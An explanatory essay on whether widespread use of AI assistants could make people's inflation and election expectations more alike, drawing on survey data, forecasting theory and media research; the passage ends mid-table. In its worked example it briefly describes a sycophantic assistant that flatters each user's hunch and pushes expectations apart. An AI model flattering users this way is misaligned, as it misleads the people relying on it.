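# Could mass use of AI assistants homogenize economic and political expectations?

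## What would it mean for AI assistants to make expectations more alike?

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them, sometimes to ask where prices are heading, whether to buy shares or who will win an election. Economists call a person's belief about a future quantity or event an expectation. People normally have very different expectations, partly because they read different things and talk to different friends. Their expectations could become more alike if many of them start taking their view of the future from a few assistants built on similar models.

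Suppose a million Americans ask an assistant, in the same week, what inflation will be over the next year. Before asking, some expected prices to fall and others expected them to rise by 10%. The assistant gives nearly all of them a figure close to 3%, and most move their own guess partway towards it.

This scenario raises four worries that people often treat as one, though none implies any of the others. The first is homogenization, meaning that the million people now disagree less because they relied on the same source. The second is common error. If 3% is badly wrong, many people are wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts no longer cancels out their mistakes. The third is that people who hear of high inflation this year will come to expect it permanently, so that their long-run expectations are no longer anchored to the central bank's target. The fourth is reflexive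 feedback, in which people act on the forecast and their actions change the inflation rate that the forecast was meant to predict.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit what people wrote. They then use sample answers and ratings of the model's own attempts to tune it to answer questions rather than merely continue text, and to follow the company's preferences on tone and caution. The model itself has no information about prices after the date its training ends, but many assistants can search the web and add the pages they find to the text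 the model works from. Without a search, a model's answer about next year's inflation can draw only on patterns in older text, where the Federal Reserve's 2% target appears repeatedly. With a search, the assistant may well quote last month's household survey, which gives people an average of what other people expect. The million people will not all read the same sentence, because the choice of each word is partly random and earlier messages in the conversation also shape the answer.

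### Why expectations matter, and how surveys measure them

Someone who expects prices to jump may buy a fridge now instead of in the spring, or ask for a bigger raise. A firm that expects its costs to climb may raise its own prices first, or put off building a plant. Cline and Rich (2026) write in *How Anchored Are Short-Run Inflation Expectations Today?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, that expectations play a critical role in consumption, investment, and wage and price setting. Voting also depends on expectations about what a party would do to the economy and whether the race is close enough to make the trip worthwhile. Politics influences economic expectations too. Hsu (2022) reported in *Expected Outcomes and Economic Implications of Midterm Elections* that in the autumn of 2022, many consumers told University of Michigan interviewers, without prompting, that the coming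 midterms would affect their economic expectations.

Most American research on household expectations relies on two surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run one of them, the Survey of Consumer Expectations, every month since 2013, with a rotating panel that now has about 1,300 members. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. Respondents assign probabilities to ranges in which inflation might fall, and the bank's researchers fit a curve to each person's probabilities and take its mean. The headline figure is the median of these means. Respondents also give a single best guess, but the New York Fed cautions that this often differs from the mean of the same person's curve.

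This method separates disagreement from uncertainty. Disagreement is the spread of expectations across people, which the bank measures as the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. Uncertainty is a person's doubt about their own forecast. An assistant could make people surer of their forecasts without changing the forecasts themselves. Disagreement also doesn't have to move with the level of expectations. In September 2025, the median one-year expectation rose from 3.2% to 3.4% while disagreement at that horizon fell (New York Fed, 2025).

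The University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers is older than the New York Fed's survey. Its staff have interviewed some 500 to 700 households a month since January 1978, by telephone and now by web. They ask about changes in "prices", while the New York Fed asks about "inflation" because research suggests that people interpret the two words differently. The surveys can give quite different results. For October 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) gives New York Fed medians of 3.9% one year ahead and 3.0% five years ahead, while the University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) gives 4.7% for the year ahead and 3.5% for the long run. A University of Texas (2025) analysis, which compared the two with other household surveys, supported Michigan's readings. The year-ahead gap of 0.8 percentage points is large compared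 with any effect one might expect from a chatbot, so researchers can detect such an effect only by comparing people who answered the same question in the same survey.

The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions each quarter from 10 to 40 people in research institutions and financial firms, by Cline and Rich's count. Their forecasts differ much less than those of households. CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*, a data vendor's copy of the New York series, shows how widely households disagree. The share expecting inflation of between 2% and 3% over the coming year reached a record high of 21.8% in May 2019 and a record low of 3.2% in May 2022. Even at the high, nearly four in five expected something else, so there is a lot of disagreement that a shared source could remove.

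Election pollsters usually ask people how they will vote, but some also ask who they think will win. *Majority of Americans Expect Democrats to Win Control of House* (Shepard, 2026) reports such "citizen forecasts" from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,062 adults, which ended a month before the 2026 midterms. For the House of Representatives, 55% expected the Democrats to win and 40% the Republicans. The public split 46% to 48% on the Senate, along party lines. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 75% expected their party to hold the chamber, while 71% of Democrats and Democratic leaners expected theirs to take it. On 4 November, the results page of ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected Democratic control of the Senate.

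Partisans can also react in opposite ways to the same news. In the Michigan data after that election, Republicans' economic expectations moved in one direction and those of Democrats and independents moved in the other, according to Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), though only the preliminary December figures were collected entirely after the vote. Identical answers from an assistant may likewise not make people's expectations more alike if people interpret them according to different loyalties.

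### Four claims that can come apart

A simpler example replaces the million people with five invented ones, who expect inflation of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8% next year. Actual inflation turns out to be 4%. The table shows how several kinds of assistant would affect their expectations. Common error is the average expectation minus actual inflation.

| What the assistant does | Expectations afterwards (%) | Average | Standard deviation | Common error |
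|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Quotes an accurate forecast of 4%; everyone moves halfway to it | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Quotes the 2% target; everyone moves halfway to it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Dwells on petrol prices; everyone adds two points | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 | +2 |
| Flatters each person's hunch; guesses move away from the middle | −2, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 |

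The accurate forecast and the 2% target reduce disagreement by the same amount, but only the target introduces a common error. Talk of petrol prices creates a large common error and leaves disagreement unchanged. The flattering assistant, which tends to agree with whatever the user has said (a trait researchers call sycophancy), drives people further apart. With the 2% target, the five people were wrong by 2.4 points on average before they asked and by 1.4 points afterwards, even though the group's average expectation became less accurate.

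Reflexive feedback also depends on pass-through, meaning how much people change their behaviour when their expectations change. Suppose that inflation would be 3% if people expected 3%, and that each extra point of expected inflation leads workers and firms to add half a point to wages and prices. If an assistant persuades people to expect 5%, inflation will be 4%. The forecast will then be one point too high, whereas it would have been two points too high if it had not changed expectations. With full pass-through, inflation would reach 5% and the forecast would appear correct. Feedback can therefore hide a shared error. In this example it does not require people to agree, because only their average expectation matters. In elections, feedback may instead make a forecast less accurate, if predicting an easy victory leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home.

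Economists take the wage and price version seriously. When long-run expectations rose in the Michigan survey in May 2026, Fortune (2026) warned that the shift could perpetuate inflation, especially if workers demanded higher pay to cover the price rises they expected. *Why did inflation rise and fall in 2021-24?* (Reis, 2026) describes several ways shocks turned into inflation, with expectations playing a part, and tests them on data from the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom. Cline and Rich write that in the 1970s, the standard cautionary case, households and businesses acted on shared beliefs that inflation would stay high, and that bringing it down in the early 1980s took a long time and greatly reduced output and employment.

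### Anchoring, and the inflation surge of 2021–23

Long-run expectations are anchored if they stay near the central bank's target when short-run inflation moves, and de-anchored if they follow it. Central banks want them anchored because a temporary shock is then more likely to remain temporary, and they can restore price stability with smaller changes in interest rates. There is no agreed way to measure this. Cline and Rich use the average squared distance between people's expectations and the target, which splits neatly in two:

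average of (expectation − target)² = (average expectation − target)² + average of (expectation − average expectation)²

They call the squared gap between the average and the target misalignment, and the rest of the score disagreement. A lower score means stronger anchoring. With a target of 2%, the five people in the table start with a score of 12, of which 4 is misalignment and 8 is disagreement. After the assistant quotes the target to them, the score falls to 3, of which 1 is misalignment and 2 is disagreement. So an assistant that always repeats the official target both reduces disagreement and strengthens anchoring, even in a year when its answer is wrong.

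If all five people agreed on 5%, however, they would score 9, which counts as better anchored than the original scattered group even though their average is now further from the target. Cline and Rich intend this, because their definition requires expectations to be close to one another as well as close to the target. For judging AI assistants, it seems safer to keep disagreement and misalignment separate, since otherwise any source that makes people agree will tend to look as if it had anchored them. The two also behave differently in practice. Cline and Rich apply the measure to one-year expectations, for which records go back to the 1960s, and find that among consumers it mostly rises and falls with disagreement. Misalignment accounts for a larger share in the bad episodes of the late 1970s, the pandemic years, and 2025.

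The inflation surge of 2021–23, when American inflation reached its highest level in four decades, is the best recent test of anchoring in the usual long-run sense. *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026) examines the New York Fed's monthly data from the period. From 2014 to 2021, the median household expected inflation of around 2.8%, whether asked about one, three or five years ahead. By June 2022, the one-year median had risen by more than 4 percentage points. The three-year median never rose by more than 1.7 points, and the five-year median stayed mostly stable. Three- and five-year expectations also began to fall almost a year before one-year expectations did, while actual inflation was still climbing. By the middle of 2023, all three were roughly equal again.

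Judged by the median, long-run inflation expectations stayed anchored, but a growing minority of households moved well below it. The share expecting deflation, meaning falling prices, at the three-year horizon rose from 9.5% in April 2021 to 26% in August 2022, and at the five-year horizon it peaked at 30%.

Something similar was under way on a smaller scale in 2026. One-year inflation expectations in the New York Fed's survey rose from 3.6% to 3.9% in September, the highest since May 2023, while five-year expectations stayed at 3%, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026). The five-year figure is one percentage point above the Fed's target. The Michigan survey is less reassuring about long-run expectations. Its October reading of 3.5% was above its 2024 range of 2.8% to 3.2%.

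Armantier and colleagues ran two special surveys to find out why long-run expectations stayed so steady in 2021–23. Respondents mostly attributed the surge in inflation to temporary, pandemic-related disruptions of supply and labour, and they generally believed that sharp increases in the price of particular goods tend to reverse. Those who expected deflation three years out were the most optimistic about the economy. Differences in how people explained the surge accounted for some of the differences in what they expected next. The million people who asked about next year would likewise get explanations from an assistant as well as figures. If it described such a shock as permanent, it could unsettle their long-run expectations without giving any long-run forecast. If it called the shock temporary, it could keep those expectations steady, even if the shock turned out to last.

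## When does a shared source make a crowd less accurate?

When an assistant gave the five people in the earlier example an incorrect figure of 2%, their average expectation became less accurate, even though most of their individual expectations moved closer to the truth. With a million people, the shared error affects the average far more than individual errors do.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

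Suppose n people forecast next year's inflation. Each person's error has a mean of zero and a variance of s², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, so that their covariance is r·s². The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which gives:

variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

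As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. If people are typically wrong by 3 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of a million forecasts is typically wrong by 0.003 points. If r is 0.05, a correlation too weak to notice between two neighbours, the average is typically wrong by about 0.67 points, and adding another million forecasts would barely reduce that error.

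If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, n forecasters are as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.05, ten people count as about 7, a hundred as about 17 and a million as about 20. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for any set of sources whose errors depend on one another.

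The formula assumes that each person is right on average, so it leaves out bias. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses a more general model in which judgements can be biased as well as correlated. It measures accuracy by the average squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the crowd's average bias, however many people take part.

Real crowds had both problems before AI assistants were widely used. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared the average forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professionals with the individual forecasts behind it. The average beat most individuals in less than 70% of cases and beat all of them in less than 2%. In simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters, the average beat most individuals practically every time. A later analysis of the same survey, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022),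 rejects the assumption that forecasts scatter symmetrically around the true value. Reia and Fontanari also found that the average tended to be further off when forecasters disagreed more, so a wide spread of opinion doesn't by itself show that a crowd is accurate.

The models behind different assistants seem to share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but I would not rely on that comparison.

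On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster's error is their probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Everyone's error depends on the same outcome, and this alone makes errors correlate. For example, the errors of two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters shared no information. A comparison with people's error correlations is therefore fair only if those also come from yes-or-no questions.

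### How far an assistant can move the average

Suppose that a fraction a of the population asks an assistant for a forecast and hears m. A user who expected x now expects (1 − w)x + w·m, where w is the weight each user gives the model's forecast. If the population's average was right beforehand and the model is wrong by e, the new average is wrong by a·w·e. The standard deviation among users falls to (1 − w) times its earlier value.

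Suppose 40% of people use the assistant (a = 0.4) and move a quarter of the way to its figure (w = 0.25), which is wrong by one percentage point. The average then moves by 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1 point, the smallest change that the published survey medians can show. Disagreement among users falls by a quarter, but across the whole population it falls by only about 9%, because the estimates of the 60% who never asked are as spread out as before. The average would move ten times as far if everyone used the assistant and moved halfway to a figure that was two points wrong.

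But the population's average is rarely right to begin with. If its error starts at B, it ends at (1 − a·w)B + a·w·e. An accurate model reduces this error, and an inaccurate one can too. If people overestimate inflation by 1.5 points and the model underestimates it by 1 point, then with a·w = 0.1 the error in the average falls from 1.5 to 1.25 points. When the model errs in the same direction as the public, it helps only if its error is smaller.

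The same holds over many forecasts. The average of the million people with r = 0.05 is typically wrong by 0.67 points. If they use a model that is typically wrong by a full point, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the typical error of the average falls to 0.61 points at a·w = 0.1. The error is lowest when a·w is about 0.31, and above 0.62 the average is less accurate than it would be without the model. A crowd that already shares errors can therefore benefit from relying a little on a mediocre source, but relying on it heavily makes the crowd less accurate. If the million people's errors had been fully independent, almost any reliance on the model would have made their average worse.

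Spiro roughly estimated a·w for an unusual crowd, the Metaculus community, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro measured how far the community's forecast moved towards the models' forecasts, after allowing for its movement towards the actual outcomes. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. This is compatible with no influence, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. Households may well defer more than Metaculus users, who are skilled forecasters and outperformed all three models. The comparison could also begin as early as February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long.

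Whether an assistant makes people's errors more correlated depends on what it replaces. Suppose people who gave a television headline a quarter of the weight in their expectations now give that weight to an equally accurate assistant. Their errors are as correlated as before. If only half of them switch, and the errors of the headline and the assistant are independent, the variance of the shared error in their average expectation is halved. If the assistant takes its answer from the report behind the headline, switching changes nothing. Correlation rises when the assistant replaces sources that differed from person to person, such as local shop prices or a relative's opinion.

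There is some evidence that models repeat errors people already shared. Spiro sorted the Metaculus questions into five topics and compared human bias with the models' bias across them. Human bias from before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' bias, while human bias from afterwards had a correlation of −0.28. Spiro infers that the models picked up existing human biases from their training data, but correlations across only five topics are weak evidence.

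The effect of an error also depends on where it enters. An assistant's wording is partly random, so two users who ask the same question may get 2.8% and 3.2%. These differences largely cancel across a million conversations, but a mistake in the model itself, or on a web page it retrieves for everyone, does not. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, with 600 people in groups of four. Over 25 rounds, participants estimated a room's temperature from a thermometer that was always right, though they had been told it might not be. From the second round they also saw one another's estimates. In some groups the researchers altered these estimates separately for each reader. In others they altered an estimate before storing it, so several people could see the same wrong number.

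The alterations came from the same range in both conditions, but groups with errors in the shared record spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. Their members influenced one another to the same degree as members of the other groups, but that influence acted on errors they had in common. Separate errors sometimes helped a group correct itself. A group of four people with a thermometer is very different from a national economy, but the experiment isolates the mechanism well.

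### When people want to match one another

The people in the examples so far cared only about being right. An investor also cares what other investors will do, and a firm setting its prices cares what its rivals will charge. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) introduced the standard model of this situation. Everyone sees a public signal y about the state of the economy and knows that everyone else sees it. Each person also has a private signal x. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its noise, with α for the public signal and β for the private signals.

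Each person then chooses an action, which should be close both to the truth and to what others choose. The letter r now stands for the strength of this matching motive, instead of a correlation. At r = 0 people care only about the truth, and as r approaches 1 they care almost only about matching. The best choice is (1 − r) times one's estimate of the truth plus r times one's estimate of the average action. When everyone reasons this way, the public signal receives the weight

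α / (α + β(1 − r))

and the private signal receives the rest. The public signal gets more than its precision warrants because it is useful twice, as evidence about the economy and as evidence about what other people are thinking.

Suppose the public signal points to inflation of 5% and a trader's private information points to 3%, with equal precision. With no matching motive, the trader would act on 4%. With a matching motive of r = 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and the trader acts on 4.6%. This is rational, but if the public signal is noisy, everyone gives its noise too much weight.

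Morris and Shin judge the result by how far people's actions are from the truth on average, since in their model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. The table applies their formulas with r = 0.75 and a private precision of 1.

| Public precision | Weight on public signal, no matching motive | Weight on public signal, r = 0.75 | Average squared error, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
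| 0 (no public signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A very noisy public signal leaves people worse off than none. Many readers took this as a warning to central banks to say less. Svensson's 2006 comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the conditions for harm are narrow. Extra public precision does harm only if r is above 1/2 and α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That limit never exceeds 1/8, so the noise in the public signal must have more than eight times the variance of the noise in one person's private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private person does. If the two signals are equally precise, people are always better off with the public one than without it.

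In their reply in the same issue, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions. But they noted that the original model leaves out the case where private signals share a flaw with the public one, as when a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. A central bank may then do better to ignore a source with the same flaw, even though using it would make the announcement more precise. This case seems more relevant to assistants, whose models learn from much of the same writing that their users read. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy as well as talk about it, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original warning.

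Svensson's result concerns the accuracy of individuals. Morris and Shin had noted that the balance is different for the accuracy of the group's average. In a large group, independent private errors cancel out but public noise remains, so the ideal weight on the public signal is close to zero. When the public and private signals are equally precise, the average action has a squared error of 0.25 when r = 0 and 0.64 when r = 0.75. The same public signal can therefore leave each person better informed while making their average less accurate. How much this matters depends on how independent people's private information is, and the record of the professional forecasters suggests that it is not very independent.

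An assistant's answer is also private, unlike a central bank's announcement. A user may not know how many others have received the same answer, and then has little reason to treat it as a guide to what they will do. Traders would give it extra weight if they came to believe that most of their rivals were consulting the same assistant. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) found in a broader class of models that a motive to match others' actions makes people respond more to public information and makes the economy more volatile. Some people gain by differing from the crowd, such as investors looking for shares that others have overlooked. Morris and Shin show that such people put extra weight on their private information.

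### Following other people's choices

Herding in the strict sense needs no common source. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and also go to A. They would have gone there whatever their tip, so their choice gives the third person no new information. The third person and everyone after them are in the same position as the second, so all 100 end up at A.

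*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often people who decide one after another end up making the wrong choice. Suppose people decide in turn whether to buy a share that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and can see earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

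1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second infers that signal from the decision. If their own agrees, they do the same, and if it conflicts, they toss a coin.
3. If the first two both bought, the third buys even with a bad signal, because the two purchases together are stronger evidence. If both declined, the third declines. If they differed, the third is back in the first person's position.
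4. Once someone ignores their own signal, their decision reveals nothing, so everyone after them reasons identically and copies it too.

If each signal is right with probability p, the chance that people eventually settle on the right choice is p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. That is 63% when each signal is right 60% of the time, and 81% when it is right 75% of the time. If a million people pooled their signals, they would be almost certain to choose correctly.

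Unlike people in a cascade, users of a shared source need not observe one another or act in any order, and each may keep most of the weight on what they already believed. If their average belief was right to begin with, the source can shift it by no more than the source's own error. In a cascade, all the information held by people after the first few is lost. Yet cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly less informative than one person's private signal can break one. If each private signal has a 75% chance of being correct, an average of ten public signals per thousand people raises the chance of being in the right cascade from 81% to 98%.

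An assistant could therefore break a cascade by bringing in independent evidence about the share, or feed one by reporting that everyone is buying. Cascades are a better model of buying a share or choosing a candidate than of inflation expectations, because a forecast can take many values and so reveals more about a person's information than a yes or no does. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the correct one.

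Even without a full cascade, seeing other people's forecasts can make a crowd less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users could normally see the current consensus before entering a forecast. In experiments in 2015, the site hid it from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen shares. Users who could see the consensus were individually more accurate on average, but the average of their forecasts was less accurate than the average of the blind forecasts. The blind forecasters were then shown the consensus and allowed to revise. Of the 13 shares in the pilot, the original blind average was more accurate for ten and the revised average for two, with one tie. Estimize switched to blind forecasting that November. This is good field evidence that information can help individuals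 while making their average less accurate, although the information here was other users' opinions rather than a forecast from outside the group.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term compares them to farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens.

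In their model, two firms want to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a common algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must take the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm has a fresh ranking, which may put at the top a good candidate the first firm missed. This second opinion can improve hiring more than the algorithm's extra accuracy does. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the average quality of the people they hire falls.

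The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms do about 4% worse than with independent evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under others it can be better than using independent rankings of equal accuracy.

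The result depends on scarcity, since two firms cannot hire the same person. The model has little bearing on inflation surveys, because one household can expect 3% inflation without preventing another from expecting the same. It more closely fits investors who all look for the same few bargains, although it leaves out the effect of their purchases on share prices.

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different one), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound it for a much wider range of cases. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best the firms could achieve by coordinating their choice of advice. They call this reassuring, though it still allows for a large loss. The guarantee also requires that each source be at least as likely to rank any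 two candidates correctly as to reverse them. It weakens as sources depart from that condition, and the proportional loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how systematically sources can be wrong.

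## How did news media move economic and political expectations before AI assistants?

Television and newspapers were people's main shared sources of information before AI assistants. In a survey that Blinder and Krueger published in 2004, 47% of Americans named television as their most important source of economic information and 19% named newspapers, according to Lamla and Lein's *The Role of Media for Consumers' Inflation Expectation Formation* (2008). Decades of research on how such sources moved expectations and votes give a baseline for judging the influence of AI assistants.

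### How professional forecasts reach households

In *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters* (2003), the economist Christopher Carroll proposed that households don't work out inflation forecasts for themselves. Each quarter, a fraction λ of them come across a news report that carries the professionals' latest forecast, and they adopt it. The rest keep the figure they already had. This gives:

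mean expectation = λ × (professional forecast) + (1 − λ) × (last quarter's mean)

Carroll estimated λ at about 0.27, so the average household updates roughly once a year.

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 3%, and then the professionals raise their forecast to 5% and leave it there. After one quarter, 27% of households expect 5% and 73% still expect 3%, so the household average is 3.54%. The gap between that average and the professionals' forecast keeps shrinking by 27% each quarter. The table shows what would happen if households updated twice as often.

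| Quarters after the change | Average (%), λ = 0.27 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.27 | Average (%), λ = 0.54 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 0.89 | 4.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 1.00 | 4.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 0.98 | 4.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4.43 | 0.90 | 4.91 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 4.84 | 0.54 | 5.00 | 0.09 |

A shared source can increase disagreement at first, because some people hear the news before others. Disagreement falls only as the rest catch up, which happens sooner if people update their expectations more often. If assistants led people to check forecasts more frequently, a survey taken just after a shock might show more disagreement than it would have without them, and a survey taken a year later might show much less. Households also eventually adopt all of the professional forecasters' mistakes.

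Carroll's model fitted the 1980s and 1990s well, but it has done worse since. Peneva, Jorento and Massaro (2015), in *Will Household Expectations Follow Professional Forecasters'?*, closely reproduced the original finding for 1981 to 2000 that past professional forecasts helped predict households' average expectations, while households' expectations didn't help predict the professionals'. When they used the median household instead of the mean, the link disappeared even for those years. For 1995 to 2014, they couldn't find it with either measure.

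They also re-estimated Carroll's equation, adding a constant to allow for a lasting gap between households' and professionals' expectations. The weight on the professional forecast fell from 0.57 in the earlier period to a statistically insignificant 0.19 in the later one. The weight on households' own previous expectations rose from 0.26 to 0.61. Long-run expectations followed the professional forecast in the late 1990s, but its weight was 0.05 from 2000 to 2014.

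Peneva and colleagues suggest that people paid attention to inflation while it was falling sharply and stopped once it was low and stable. So λ probably depends on how much inflation seems to matter at the time. In calm years, a good forecast may reach few households even if it is freely available. The Federal Reserve's January 2012 announcement of its 2% target had some effect on professionals' long-run expectations, but Peneva and colleagues cite earlier research that found no effect on households' expectations.

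### How much news, and how gloomy

If attention varies, the amount of coverage should affect how quickly people update. Doms and Morin tested this in *Consumer Sentiment, the Economy, and the News Media* (2004) by counting articles in 30 American newspapers that had "recession" or "economic slowdown" in the headline or first paragraph. They left out articles about foreign economies and built similar indexes for layoffs and economic recovery. They compared the indexes with consumer sentiment in the Michigan survey, controlling for economic conditions and professional forecasts. People updated their views about twice as often when coverage was heavy as when it was light.

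The tone of coverage also affected economic sentiment. The recession of the early 1990s was much milder than that of the early 1980s, yet newspapers and the television networks' evening news mentioned recession more often. Sentiment fell further than economic conditions alone would explain. The effect of a burst of recession stories faded fairly quickly, so it took repeated bursts to keep sentiment low. Coverage influenced people's views of business conditions more than their views of their own finances, which they could judge without the news.

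More recession stories could even raise sentiment under some conditions. This makes sense if heavy coverage prompts people to update views that are gloomier than the current news.

Lamla and Lein measured the effects of the volume and tone of inflation news separately, using a media research firm's coding of German newspaper and television reports from 1998 to 2007. More reports brought consumers' expectations closer to those of professional forecasters. Reports of rising inflation had more effect than reports of falling inflation and made expectations less accurate, especially after euro notes and coins replaced the mark. In the published version, Lamla and Lein (2014) again found that intensive reporting improves accuracy, but that the benefit depends on the tone of the reports.

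In their model, heavier news coverage leads more people to adopt the reported view, including any slant. Like an inaccurate assistant, slightly biased coverage can therefore help a badly informed public but mislead a well-informed one.

These studies compare national averages over time, so it is hard to tell whether news changes expectations or newspapers write about inflation because people are already worried. *News Selection and Household Inflation Expectations* (Chahrour, Shapiro and Wilson, 2024) compares changes within the same household, using the Michigan survey, which interviews many households twice, six months apart. Interviewers first ask what economic news people have heard, then what inflation they expect. The paper controls for anything that affected all households in a given month. To exclude people who had gone looking for inflation news, it relies on those who mentioned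 it only as a second item. Hearing about higher prices raised one-year expectations by about 0.4 percentage points. Hearing about lower prices had no discernible effect.

News of rising prices moves inflation expectations more than news of falling prices. One explanation is that newspapers write more about inflation when it is high, so readers can take the mere presence of a story as a sign of high inflation. A report of rising prices reinforces that signal, while a report of falling prices conflicts with it, and the two largely cancel out.

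The effect on the national average is modest. At the peak in May 2022, 43% of households reported hearing about higher prices. If each of them raised its inflation expectation by 0.4 percentage points, the average would rise by less than 0.2 points. Chahrour and colleagues' rough calculation is that media coverage could explain 5% to 21% of the rise in household inflation expectations during the Covid era.

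People see shop prices for themselves. G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, argues that high prices, rather than news coverage, explain why American consumers remain so gloomy. Everyday essentials cost roughly 10% to 15% more than if prices had followed their pre-pandemic trend. The Michigan data support part of this argument. When food and petrol prices rise, more people report hearing about inflation, even after adjusting for newspaper coverage. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, the link disappears after the same adjustment. People apparently need the media to learn about the less visible part of inflation, and an assistant would probably have more influence on their views of that part too.

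### An experiment with 20,000 Americans

The best evidence on how a single piece of information changes expectations comes from Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*. In mid-2018 they surveyed about 20,000 members of a consumer panel. Respondents expected inflation of 2.5% on average, compared with actual inflation of 2.3%. Fewer than 20% correctly gave the Fed's inflation target as 2%, and almost 40% put it at 10% or more.

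The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. One group received no information, and each of the others read one item in the table. Everyone then gave a new inflation forecast, and many answered again three and six months later. The figures are changes in expected inflation, in percentage points, relative to the group that received no information.

| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
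|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year (2.3%) | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Fed's inflation target (2%) | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Fed's inflation forecast (1.9%) | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
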